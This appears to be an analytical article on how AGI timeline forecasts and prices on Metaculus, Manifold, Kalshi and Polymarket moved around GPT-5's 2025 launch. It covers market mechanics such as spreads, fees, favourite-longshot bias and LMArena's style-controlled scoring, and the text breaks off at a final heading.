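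The size of the year's change depends heavily on the starting date. The median moved to November 2033, a change of 22 months from its position in late December, 28 months from its position on Wiblin's starting date (he rounds this up to two and a half years), and 43 months from its position on 22 February.

Wiblin also said that belief in short timelines spread widely through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, and that sentiment reversed in the second half of 2025. The winter fall in the Metaculus median fits the first part of that account. The second part is harder to check. If the reversal began only in July, forecasters must have added 27 months to the date in less than six weeks. If it began in the spring, Metaculus forecasters changed direction earlier than Wiblin remembered.

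### The weak AGI date

The weak AGI question has readings from shortly before and shortly after the launch, which the strong question lacks.

| Date of reading | 25% date | Median date | 75% date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | — | 2 October 2027 | — | — |
| 21 December 2024 | 10 September 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 5 October 2029 | 1,554 |
| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 1,663 |
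| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 | 1,674 |
| Late October 2025 | — | 27 September 2027 | — | — |
| 30 October 2025 | — | 17 October 2027 | — | About 1,700 |
| 22 November 2025 | — | 19 November 2027 | — | About 1,700 |

On 18 July the question by Anthony had a median date of 2 May 2027. By 31 August, more than three weeks after the launch, the median date was 13 days earlier. The 25% date was 12 days later and the 75% date 27 days later, so the forecast had become very slightly less certain. If GPT-5 had shocked these forecasters, their forecast should have shown some sign of it by then.

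That evidence is weaker than it looks because only 11 new forecasters joined the question between the two readings, and together they carried about 13% of the weight. Earlier forecasters may have revised their forecasts, but the forecaster count does not include revisions. The median may have stayed flat because forecasters saw GPT-5 and did not change their minds, or because most of them did not return to the question that month.

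The weak AGI date then moved six months later in two months, from 19 April 2027 on 31 August to 17 October 2027 on 30 October. On 22 November, Metaculus displayed a date another month later. Some of this shift was bound to happen as early dates passed without a qualifying system. In December 2024, Anthony's question gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by 10 September 2025, and forecasters who had put probability on that summer had to move it to later dates.

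One more reading is too doubtful for the table. The sidebar of Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) gives 3 February 2027 for weak AGI and July 2033 for strong AGI. A search listing dates the page to 26 June 2025, but the copy itself dates from 14 November. The weak AGI date would fit June but cannot be right for November, when the other readings were October and November 2027. The strong AGI date would fit November but is hard to reconcile with June, since the median was only July 2032 in August. The two dates may come from different days. Treating the strong AGI date as a June value would suggest that the forecast came forward by a year just before GPT-5 was released, and there is no other evidence of that.

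The forecast date for weak AGI moved almost ten months earlier between 23 November and 21 December 2024, but by 23 November 2025 it was seven weeks later than where it had started. Because a year had passed, the forecast wait still shrank, from about 34 months in November 2024 to about 24 months in November 2025.

Forecasters also came to expect a shorter wait between weak AGI and superintelligence. casens's question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. The community prediction fell from 42 months on 23 November 2024 to 33 months on 30 October 2025. The crowd was small, with 283 people at the first reading and 332 at the second, and the range at the second reading ran from nine months to more than eleven years. Still, the change is the opposite of what one would expect if forecasters had lost faith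 in AI progress.

### Other Metaculus questions in the same weeks

Metaculus forecasts about Turing tests moved little after the launch. The median for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 March 2029 on 25 August 2025, 11 April 2029 on 19 September and 10 May 2029 on 30 October. It moved 61 days later over 66 days, so the forecast time remaining barely changed. The 75% date moved from September to October 2033. The question had 174 forecasters on both 25 August and 19 September.

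The Metaculus community prediction on the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor was 85% on both 19 September and 30 October, and the question gained one forecaster between those dates. A broader question, on whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, was at 96% on both days.

On 30 October, the 75% date on the strong AGI question was June 2045, so its forecasters gave AGI at least a 25% chance of arriving later, while those on the parity question were almost sure of parity by 2040. Much of the strong AGI question's long tail, where the dates moved furthest, may therefore reflect its robotics requirement and the tests that nobody runs.

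### "AGI When?" on Manifold

Manifold's nearest equivalent is *AGI When?*, which supplies the "Big Clock" on the site's AI page and gives an "expected" year as its headline. Saved copies of it are harder to date than copies of Metaculus pages, because a copy can show the page as it was before the day it was saved. The saved date is therefore only the latest possible date for the price. For example, a copy saved on 14 December 2025 shows a trading volume of 650,000 mana, but the market had already reached 970,000 mana by 8 April 2025, and volume cannot fall. The comments in that copy also debate whether o1, a model from September 2024, matters much.

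| Copy saved | Expected year | Mana traded | Probable date of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2025 | 2032 | 650,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| 8 April 2025 | 2031 | 970,000 | Early April 2025 |
| 18 May 2025 | 2034 | 980,000 | April or May 2025 |
| 9 May 2026 | 2046 | 1.1 million | Between May 2025 and February 2026 |
| 7 March 2026 | 2036 | 1.1 million | February or March 2026 |
| 7 March 2026 | 2038 | 1.1 million | February or March 2026 |

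No row in the table can be firmly dated to between May 2025 and February 2026, the period that includes GPT-5's launch. Between spring 2025 and early 2026, the expected year of AGI moved two to seven years later. But the largest reliably dated change came before the launch, when the expected year moved from 2031 to 2034 between April and May while traders exchanged only about 10,000 mana.

Such swings are possible because Manifold's headline year is a mean. One trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, although the headline year was 2031. A median would have been 2029 or earlier. Another trader explained that the site multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results.

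A mean is very sensitive to the probability of the last option on the list. Traders treat 2049 as "2049 or later" because the market resolves to that year if nothing has happened by the end of 2048. If they move 15 points of probability from 2029 to 2049, the mean rises by 15% of 20 years, or three years. In the example above, the same change would reduce the probability before 2030 from 62% to 47% and move the median only from 2029 or earlier to 2030 or a little later. A change this small could have caused the rise between April and May.

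The reading of 2046 is the hardest to believe. If every trader who expected AGI soon had settled on 2030, a mean of 2046 would require 84% of the probability to be on 2049. The copy of Manifold's page that shows this reading lacks the comments from February 2026, so it probably dates from earlier, perhaps just after a single trader made a large bet. In autumn 2024, a trader had pointed out that one person could move the expected year significantly unless others were ready to push it back. At the time, 2043 was priced at three times the years on either side, and no one gave a reason.

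Even two copies saved on the same day, 7 March 2026, show different Manifold dates, 2036 in one and 2038 in the other, though their comments and rounded volume are the same. That two-year difference is as large as many of the movements that commentators treat as news.

By early 2026, some traders also had reasons for choosing a late year that had little to do with AI progress. One sold a position and called the market "fundamentally flawed" because they expected the requirement for a deceptive model to delay a yes resolution by years.

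Manifold's version of the strong AGI question has the opposite problem, in that its forecast barely moves because hardly anyone trades. *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an expected year of 2036.04 in a copy saved on 7 April 2025 and 2036.38 in one saved a year later. Both copies list 23 traders and a volume of about 12,000 mana. The Metaculus median for the same event rose by more than three years between February 2025 and January 2026. The steady Manifold forecast doesn't show that traders considered GPT-5 and kept their estimates.

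RemNi's yearly series gives a median instead of a mean, but only for February 2025. Ånestrand recorded a 47% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 57% chance before 2029, which puts the median at about April 2028. Without a later dated reading, the series' movement over the year is unknown. For the AGI Timelines Dashboard, there is also only one reading, a combined median of 2031 on 23 May 2026, so its movement in summer 2025 is unknown too.

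### Prices for the Long Bets Turing test

Manifold also has a market on whether an AI will pass the Long Bets version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. It was Manifold's most popular market on near-term AGI, according to the trader who later used it to measure the effect of GPT-5. It is a yes-or-no market, so forecasts about the distant future cannot distort it as they do *AGI When?*.

The main market's price was 58% in the copy of *AGI When?* from 8 April 2025. A duplicate market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, had 63 traders and a price of 60% in a copy saved on 13 July. A copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* saved on 4 November shows the main market at 52% in its sidebar.

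The 52% in the November copy probably dates from spring 2025 or earlier. That copy still offers newcomers a sweepstakes bonus, as Manifold's pages did in April and May 2025, while a Manifold page saved in October 2025 offers only play money. This leaves no usable price from the weeks after GPT-5's launch, so the three numbers are not good evidence of a fall of six or eight points after it.

Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in September and October, while Manifold's traders gave him between 52% and 60% in every reading. That gap of at least 25 points is larger than any shift on either platform during the year. Both questions concern the same bet, so wording cannot explain most of the gap. One commenter on Manifold thought the best chance of a yes was for Kapor to concede without any test. Metaculus forecasters may have worried less about the obstacles to holding a test, or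 have been slower to revise an old forecast.

### The market that asked about GPT-5 in advance

One Manifold user tried to settle the matter before the launch with a market called *Will GPT-5 make Manifold think very near-term AGI is more likely?* Its rules, as they stand on Manifold, work as follows:

1. The starting value is the price of the Long Bets market at midnight before OpenAI unveils GPT-5. For a launch on 7 August 2025, that means the very start of that day.
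2. About a month later, at a time that the creator does not disclose, the creator looks up the price again.
3. If it has risen at all, even by a fraction of a percentage point, the market resolves to Yes. If it has fallen or stayed the same, the market resolves to No.

The launch had to be formal, with a presentation or a paper on benchmarks, and some people outside OpenAI and Microsoft had to have access to the model. A poll of Manifold users would have decided whether OpenAI's next flagship model counted if it had another name. GPT-5 clearly met the launch and access conditions, and OpenAI kept the name. The creator chose the Long Bets test as a "decent proxy" for AGI and promised not to bet.

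The author fixed the measure before anyone knew the result, which is a great strength of the design. Its weakness is that it records only the direction of the change, so a fall from 58% to 57.9% and a fall to 30% would both resolve to No. A price on a play-money site can easily drift by a point or two in a month without any news, and it should also tend to slip as the deadline approaches and no one has passed the test.

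Traders could also influence the result. The rules include a warning that somebody might put 1,000 mana on Yes in the Long Bets market just to win this one. If the Long Bets market had a pool of 10,000 shares of each kind, such a bet would raise its price from 50% to about 55%, and any rise is enough to win. The secret closing time offers some protection, because a manipulator would have to keep the price up for days while other traders profited from pushing it down.

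The price was 9% in a copy saved on 13 October 2025. By then, 45 traders had traded a total of 3,739 mana, less than four new accounts get for free. Taken at face value, the price means traders thought the Long Bets price had almost certainly not risen.

As with other Manifold copies, the 9% could be older than its saved date, perhaps even older than GPT-5, but its low level suggests that traders had already seen what happened after the launch. If they had known beforehand that the Long Bets price would very probably fall within a month or so, they could have bet No there straight away, and the price would have fallen in advance. A forecast made before the launch should therefore have put the chance of a rise not too far below 50%. The 9% is the best available evidence that GPT-5 did not make Manifold's traders more hopeful about the Turing test, but it comes from a few dozen people and doesn't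 show how far the Long Bets price fell, or whether it fell at all.

The creator could have resolved the market in September 2025 by looking at the Long Bets price chart. In a copy of the Manifold page saved on 9 May 2026, the market was still open at 11%, with one more trader than in October. Someone sure of the answer could buy No for about 89 mana and collect 100, but only once the creator resolved it.

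## How did AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket trade, and how much money stood behind them?

In February 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at about a quarter. By late 2025, they put the chance of an announcement in 2026 at roughly half that. GPT-5 launched between these two dates, but there are no dated prices for these contracts from that period, so the fall can't be tied to the launch.

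AGI contracts attracted little money. People traded about $358,000 in total on Polymarket's 2025 AGI contract, while bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million late that year, according to The Information.

### The dated prices

All the prices below are for an announcement by OpenAI before the start of the year shown. A dash marks a missing value.

| Date of reading | Exchange | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 |
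|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Polymarket | 27% | — | — | — |
| February 2025 | Kalshi | 24% | — | — | — |
| Late 2025 | Both | — | 11% to 15% | — | — |
| About late February 2026 | Kalshi | Settled No | 16% | 28% | 48% |
| About early April 2026 | Kalshi | Settled No | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| 18 May 2026 | Polymarket | — | 14% | — | — |

The February 2025 readings come from Ånestrand, and the late 2025 range comes from The Information. The Kalshi prices for 2026 come from two third-party sites, Octagon AI and Solflare. The machine-written text that accompanies Octagon AI's prices is unreliable, and in early 2026 it still contained a forecast of AGI "before 2026". But the prices are close to those Solflare listed some weeks later.

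The price of the 2025 contract must have fallen during the summer even if nobody changed their mind about OpenAI, because a contract with a deadline loses value as time runs out. If traders thought in early February that an announcement was equally likely on every remaining day of the year, a price of 27% would have dropped to about 13% by 7 August and to below 6% by the end of October. If the price had halved by the launch, that would therefore not be evidence of disappointment.

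The launch was also an obvious occasion for OpenAI to announce AGI, and it passed without that announcement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* was at 9% in a copy saved on 22 July 2025, though only 12 people had traded on it, for a total of 288 mana. When Altman called GPT-5 a step on the path to AGI, he implied that it was not AGI yet. Traders could reasonably have lowered the price of the 2025 contract on launch day, however good they thought the model was.

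Comparing contracts with similar amounts of time left avoids most of this problem. The 2025 contract had almost eleven months left in February, and the 2026 contract had a little over a year left in late 2025. The 2026 contract cost about half as much despite the longer period, so traders had become more doubtful that an announcement was near.

But they may have been thinking about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as much as about its technology. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) opened on the morning of 28 October 2025, the day the two companies revised their terms. All trading in the new market took place under the expert-panel rule, which did not exist in February.

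There is no dated 2025 price for Kalshi's contract on an AI passing a Turing test before 2030. The closest substitutes are forecasts of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which stood at 85% on Metaculus in August and 60% on Manifold in July. These differ too much to use either in place of Kalshi's price.

### How much money was at stake

Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* counts 5,290 trades by about 1,000 traders on the Polymarket contract, an average of $68 per trade and $358 per trader. Trading volume overstates the money at risk at any one time, because every resale of a share adds to the volume.

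By the end, Yes shares in the contract sold for a tenth of a cent, and 19 of the last 25 entries in the record were worth less than 10 cents each. In the same list, one trader sold 2,250 No shares at 99.9 cents, giving up $2.25 to get the rest of the money before the contract paid out.

The contract for 2026 drew even less. By mid-May 2026, people had traded $68,632 on it, or about $340 a day since it opened. Polymarket called this "strong engagement" on its page. On 18 May, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded $10 of trading in 24 hours and $9,100 of liquidity.

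These amounts are ordinary for serious questions on the two exchanges. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) searched about 194,000 markets for ones whose forecasts might be useful to somebody. The median market on a risk such as war or bank failure had $82,000 of trading, and the median on a policy outcome had about $30,000. The 2025 AGI contract was well above both. The article's author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of prediction markets.

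Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI was much smaller. In April 2026 it had about $1,500 of open interest (the total of contracts held and not yet settled) and a bid-ask spread of 8 cents. If the price was wrong by 8 points, a better-informed trader who took the right side of as many contracts as were then open would expect to make $120 before fees (8% of $1,500). The trader might have to wait years for that profit, so few people would do careful research to earn it.

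### Spreads, single traders and stale quotes

Wide spreads can make a price appear to move when it hasn't. Around late February 2026, Kalshi's "before 2030" contract cost 48 cents for Yes and 57 cents for No. Exactly one of the two will pay $1, so buying No at 57 cents is in effect selling Yes at 43 cents. The spread was therefore 5 cents, the difference between the 48 cents a buyer paid for Yes and the 43 cents a seller could get. Solflare's April price of 44% lies within that range, so the apparent fall from 48% to 44% could have happened without any change in traders' offers or their opinions about AI.

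In a thin market, one person can also cause a real jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only Yes shares on offer are 20 at 40 cents, 50 at 44 cents and 100 at 50 cents. A buyer who takes all of them spends $80 and leaves the last traded price at 50%, ten points above where it started. Early in 2025, a single bet of 500 mana moved the probability on Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* from 23% to 15%. That market covered nearly the same event as Polymarket's contract, and the eight-point drop was about two thirds of the fall on the real-money exchanges during all of 2025.

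The opposite problem is a stale price. An offer stays in the order book until someone accepts it or its owner withdraws it, so a quote made before a piece of news can still be displayed afterward. Polymarket's 2026 contract rose by half a point on the day when trading totaled $10. If big news had come that day, the displayed price would have depended on whether one or two people were paying attention.

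People who post offers on an AGI announcement also have a reason to keep those offers small or far apart, because OpenAI's staff may know what the company will say. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that trades carry more private information in "single-name" markets than in broad ones. A market on one company's announcement is single-name. Spreads in single-name markets were only modestly wider, however, because the people posting offers made enough from uninformed traders to cover their losses to informed ones.

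### When a later deadline is cheaper

In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI had a higher listed price for its 2030 deadline than for its 2031 deadline. These prices can't both be correct as probabilities, because any announcement before the 2030 deadline would also come before the 2031 deadline.

In a busy market, traders would remove such an error within minutes, because it offers a certain profit. Suppose Yes on the 2030 deadline is at 45 cents and Yes on the 2031 deadline is at 42 (the prices are invented). A trader buys No on 2030 for 55 cents and Yes on 2031 for 42, a total of 97 cents. There are three possible outcomes:

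- If a company announces AGI before the 2030 deadline, the Yes share pays $1 and the No share pays nothing.
- If the first announcement comes between the two deadlines, both shares pay, for a total of $2.
- If no company announces AGI before either deadline, the No share pays $1.

The trader gets at least $1 for 97 cents whatever happens. But Kalshi charges a fee. According to River Markets' *Kalshi fees*, a trader who accepts an existing offer pays

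7% × price × (1 − price)

on each contract. That is 1.7 cents on each of the two shares, 3.4 cents in all, so the "certain profit" of 3 cents becomes a small loss. An 8-cent spread would make things worse, since the listed prices may be prices at which nobody is willing to sell. A gap of a few cents in the wrong direction can therefore last for months with no one acting irrationally.

### What a correct "no" earns

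The money tied up in a distant contract gives traders another reason to leave a wrong price alone. Kalshi's prices from late February 2026 show how much this matters. Take a trader who buys No on the "before 2030" contract. The share costs 57 cents and the fee is 1.7 cents, so the outlay is 58.7 cents. If OpenAI announces nothing by the deadline, the trader receives $1 about 3.84 years later. The annual return is

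(1 ÷ 0.587)^(1 ÷ 3.84) − 1 ≈ 15%.

That is an excellent return for someone who is certain there will be no announcement. A trader who puts the chance of an announcement at 40% expects to receive only 60 cents, a gain of about 2% over almost four years, and would do better with a savings account that pays 4% a year. To match the savings account, the trader must think the chance is below 32%.

The same sum for buyers of Yes gives an upper limit. Between the two limits lies a range of opinions for which neither side of the contract is worth buying:

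| Contract | Cost of No with fee | Yearly return if No is certain | Opinions with no reason to trade, no interest on the stake | The same, if the exchange pays 4% on the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 85.9¢ | 20% | 11% to 18% | 14% to 17% |
| Before 2028 | 74.4¢ | 17% | 20% to 32% | 26% to 29% |
| Before 2030 | 58.7¢ | 15% | 32% to 58% | 41% to 50% |

The ranges assume that traders care only about their expected return, hold to the deadline and could earn 4% elsewhere. The upper limits without interest are slightly too high, because a Yes contract pays out as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement.

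If the exchange pays no interest, a displayed price of 48% for "before 2030" is compatible with everyone's estimate lying anywhere between 32% and 58%. Interest on the stake removes most of that range, leaving only the part due to the spread and fees. The range is narrow either way for the contract on an OpenAI announcement in 2026, which had ten months to run, so tied-up money can't explain its 15% price. A trader who was sure that OpenAI would make no announcement could have earned 20% a year by betting on it, so either few traders were sure or few were looking at the contract.

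The effect is strongest for events that almost everyone rules out. Even if an announcement before 2030 were known to be impossible, buying No in February 2026 would have earned more than the savings account only if Yes traded above nearly 15 cents. With one year to run, that threshold is about 4 cents. Fees matter less because they are only a fraction of a cent at these prices, and Struct lists none for Polymarket's 2025 contract. But even a fraction of a cent is a noticeable part of the gain when No can earn only 2 or 3 cents. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found the same for weather contracts, where the expensive No side of an unlikely outcome won often but left little profit after fees.

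### Do traders overpay for unlikely outcomes?

Economists have long known that bets on unlikely outcomes tend to return less than bets on likely ones, which they call the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this bias in data on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Low-priced contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. Bartlett adds that Kalshi's traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No, a description that fits a yearly contract on AGI.

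*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), the largest study of Polymarket, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned if held to the end. For purchases below 10 cents, the estimated return depends on the method. Buyers would have lost 19 cents per dollar, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true loss could be zero. They would have lost 6% if every contract counts equally, but gained 4% if related contracts are first grouped by event. In the technology category, purchases below 10 cents lost about 20% by either of the two main methods, but only the one that weights contracts equally gives a clear result.

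A 19% loss on cheap contracts implies only a small error when the price is read as a forecast. If a share costs 3 cents and is really worth 2.4, the buyer loses a fifth of the money, but the forecast is off by only 0.6 of a percentage point. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe put the average error across all purchases below 10 cents at about a quarter of a point. The announcement contracts were above that range, trading at 11 cents or more at every dated reading. Buyers in the study lost the most at around 20 to 25 cents, close to the price on both exchanges in February 2025 for an announcement that year.

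Distance in time matters more. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, built a model in which a longer wait pushes prices towards this bias, then confirmed it with market data. Prices were fairly accurate near the deadline and significantly biased for distant events. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the effect on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket. Le's method can be put in terms of odds. At a price of 15 cents, the odds of Yes are 15 to 85, or 0.176. If prices have no overall lean towards Yes or No, the true odds are the odds from the price raised to some power *b*:

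true odds = (odds from the price)^*b*

When *b* is 1, prices match the actual odds. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. On Kalshi, Le found that *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained.

With *b* at 1.32, a price of 15 cents corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and a price of 27 cents to about 21%. The correction lowers both the early and the late 2025 readings, but the fall between them remains. It is only a rough guide because Le has no category for technology. For contracts with more than a month left, *b* ranges from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, so the true chance behind a 15-cent price could be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Le also treats a contract with five weeks left like one with four years left.

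The evidence is mixed on whether tied-up money explains the bias. Some groups of Polymarket contracts let traders back several mutually exclusive outcomes with the same dollar. If a shortage of cash kept unlikely outcomes overpriced, buyers of cheap shares should lose less in those groups. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they lost more, 26% compared with 10% elsewhere, but the comparison was between different events, so other differences could be responsible. The pair also estimated a 21% loss in markets that charged no fee, although the true loss there could be zero too.

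### Can a small market still be informative?

There is some evidence for trusting large AGI markets and ignoring small ones. Asterisk's analysis found that markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. AGI contracts fall in that group because they run for a year or more. Election markets provide similar evidence. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model of the national presidential race. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for six days and attracted little money, were less accurate.

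More money does not necessarily make prices less biased, however. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided purchases into four groups by how much had already been traded in the same market. Buyers of cheap shares lost 29% in the group with the most prior trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three. One explanation they offer is that prices depend on how much money backs each side, not on how many independent people supplied it. Le likewise found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets were made at prices further from the true probabilities than small trades, though trade size made little difference in most other categories.

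The best argument for taking the announcement contracts seriously is that their prices were close on two separate exchanges. Polymarket and Kalshi were 3 points apart in February 2025, at most 4 apart late that year, and 1 point apart in readings from April and May 2026. The exchanges have different customers and currencies, and slightly different rules. Some traders may watch both sites and copy prices or exploit any difference, which would explain part of the agreement, but even that requires people to pay attention. The prices for Kalshi's three deadlines were also in the right order at both readings in 2026, unlike those for its smaller contract on any company.

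A fall from about 25% to about 13% is larger than either the spreads on the OpenAI contracts or the price effect of tying up money for a year, so even a small market can reveal it. A move of 2 or 3 points in the week of a product launch would be smaller than both, so it would not be meaningful even with a complete price history.

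## What did traders do in the days and hours around the launch?

In August 2025 people traded far more on GPT-5 itself than on AGI. Some bet on when it would be released. Days before the launch, Polymarket's traders gave a release that week a 75% chance, while Metaculus's final estimate was a week after the actual release. Others bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. OpenAI's price in that market fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on launch day, and people soon cited the fall as evidence that GPT-5 had flopped. But the market paid out based on one website's score, which could be calculated in two ways, and GPT-5 probably came first under the method the market didn't use.

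### When would OpenAI release GPT-5?

At the start of launch week, Polymarket's price implied a 75% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by Sunday 10 August. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes the rising odds to public hints, including Sam Altman's appearance on Theo Von's podcast, his comments on X and leaks to the press. It also mentions speculation that insiders were behind large purchases by new accounts.

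A share bought at 75 cents would pay $1 after the release, a gain of a third in less than a week. Someone who knew the date and had enough money would have kept buying until the price was close to $1. If insiders were trading at that point, they were probably few or betting small amounts.

Struct has records of five Polymarket contracts on the release date:

| GPT-5 released | Outcome | Volume | Traders |
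|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 August | No | $872,000 | 880 |
| On 6 August | No | $245,000 | 307 |
| On 8 August | No | $130,000 | 359 |
| By 10 August | Yes | $3 million | 1,481 |
| By 15 August | Yes | $1 million | 1,104 |

Each contract would resolve Yes only if OpenAI opened GPT-5 to the general public. An open beta or open waiting list would have counted, but not a closed beta. Together, the five contracts drew about $5.2 million in trading volume, almost 15 times as much as Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement in 2025. As in the AGI contract, some of the volume came from traders selling before the contract resolved. Struct shows one trader selling 14,831 Yes shares at 99.9 cents each in the contract for 15 August.

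Metaculus was slower. Its question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) had about 1,200 forecasters and a final community estimate of 14 August. A second question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), had 113 forecasters and a final estimate of 12 August. The two estimates are inconsistent, since OpenAI could hardly release a model to the public two days before announcing it.

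Old forecasts are the most likely reason for the delay. When a question has 1,200 forecasters, Metaculus's weighting rule gives half the weight to about 50 of the newest forecasts. If 50 people had returned in launch week and put all their probability on dates up to 10 August, the median would have moved into that week. Few forecasters had much reason to return, because Metaculus averages their scores over the life of a question, and the last week made up less than 1% of the time since this one opened in March 2023. On Polymarket, a trader who made the same update could earn a profit of a third of their stake in days.

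Polymarket's success with the release date is weak evidence that its AGI prices are accurate. By early August, people at OpenAI knew roughly when they planned to release GPT-5 and left clues that traders could find, but nobody has comparable knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

### OpenAI's price on launch day

Polymarket's "Which company has best AI model end of August?" was a group of 12 contracts, one for each possible answer. Its total volume was $7.5 million, according to Accrue's listing of the market. That was a large part of the month's betting on AI. Raab (2025) reports that trading across AI prediction markets had surged to around $20 million for the month by 19 August.

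The best-known account of the price swing comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models. He wrote that OpenAI dropped from 75% to 14% in the space of an hour on launch night. He gave no clock times and no prices for Google. Since only one company could win, the 12 prices should have added up to about 100%, which at least limits what Google's could have been:

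| Time | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, before the drop | 75% | At most about 25% |
| Up to an hour later | 14% | At most about 86% |
| After the check on 31 August | Settled No | Settled Yes |

Both Metaculus questions list the launch time as 17:00 on 7 August, probably in UTC, which would be 1 p.m. in New York. Without timestamped trades, it is unclear whether the price fell during OpenAI's presentation or some hours later. There are also no dated prices for either company between 7 August and the settlement.

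The purchase prices in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* are at least consistent with Marcus's figures. One trader had bought No shares at an average of 26.8 cents, which implies that OpenAI had about a 73% chance. Others had paid between 16 and 52 cents for Yes. One of them still held 1,342 Yes shares that had cost about $700 and paid nothing.

The volume of the OpenAI contract is uncertain. Six rival contracts account for about $5.7 million of the $7.5 million, which leaves about $1.8 million for OpenAI and the five remaining options. Traders traded more on xAI ($1.7 million) than on Google ($1.3 million), the eventual winner.

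### The rule that settled the market

The market's rules used scores from LMArena to determine which model was best. On that website, users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena uses the votes to score each model. The winner would be the company whose model had the highest score on the text leaderboard, "with the style control off", at noon New York time on 31 August.

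If two models had the same score, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win, so a tie between Google and OpenAI would have gone to Google.

Polymarket's rule also paid out in full on the top scorer, however small its lead. In a copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,451 points. Two Claude models and OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 follow five to ten points behind, and the site ranks all four joint first because their scores are too close to separate reliably. On LMArena's scale, a model with a ten-point lead over another would win about 51.4% of their contests.

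OpenAI still had some chance after the launch because leaderboard scores can change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that GPT-5 joined the text leaderboard on 7 August, the day of its release, so its first score must have come almost entirely from votes in anonymous testing before the launch. In September, Arena began to label such scores "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived. On 15 August, Arena also added three more versions of GPT-5, any of which could have resolved the market in OpenAI's favour.

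### What style control adjusts for

Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold text and lists, so a model can gain points through presentation without being more accurate or useful. Style control is a statistical adjustment intended to remove this advantage. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains how it works.

The ordinary score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model a strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that A wins a vote is

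1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The computer picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. With style control on, it fits an extra term for the difference in style between the two answers:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *c* × *s*)).

*s* measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and *c* measures how much voters care about that feature. Length, headings, bold text and lists each have a separate term. The calculation for length starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts, divided by their sum (tokens are short pieces of text). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20 ÷ 1,020, or 0.02. The same 20-token difference gives 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, because one is twice as long as the other.

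The calculation can separate style from strength because the same two models are compared many times, and the difference in length between their answers varies. If A wins more often when its answer is much longer, some of its success is due to length. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and that the other features had much smaller effects.

Style control can reverse the order of two models, as in this invented example. Suppose voters prefer Gemini to GPT-5 in 51.4% of contests, which puts Gemini ten points ahead with style control off. Suppose also that Gemini's answers average 900 tokens and GPT-5's average 600, and that a length advantage of this size is worth 25 points, as estimated from all the votes. With style control on, the same votes put GPT-5 ahead by 15 points, because the 25 points no longer count towards Gemini's strength.

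Similar reversals happened when the site first published style-controlled rankings in 2024. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

But style control doesn't reveal a model's true quality. Li and colleagues warn that length and quality can go together, as when a model gives a longer and better answer by explaining its reasoning. The adjustment may then take away points the model deserved. Readers also care about how clear and thorough an answer is, so the unadjusted score partly measures qualities they value.

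### Why Google won

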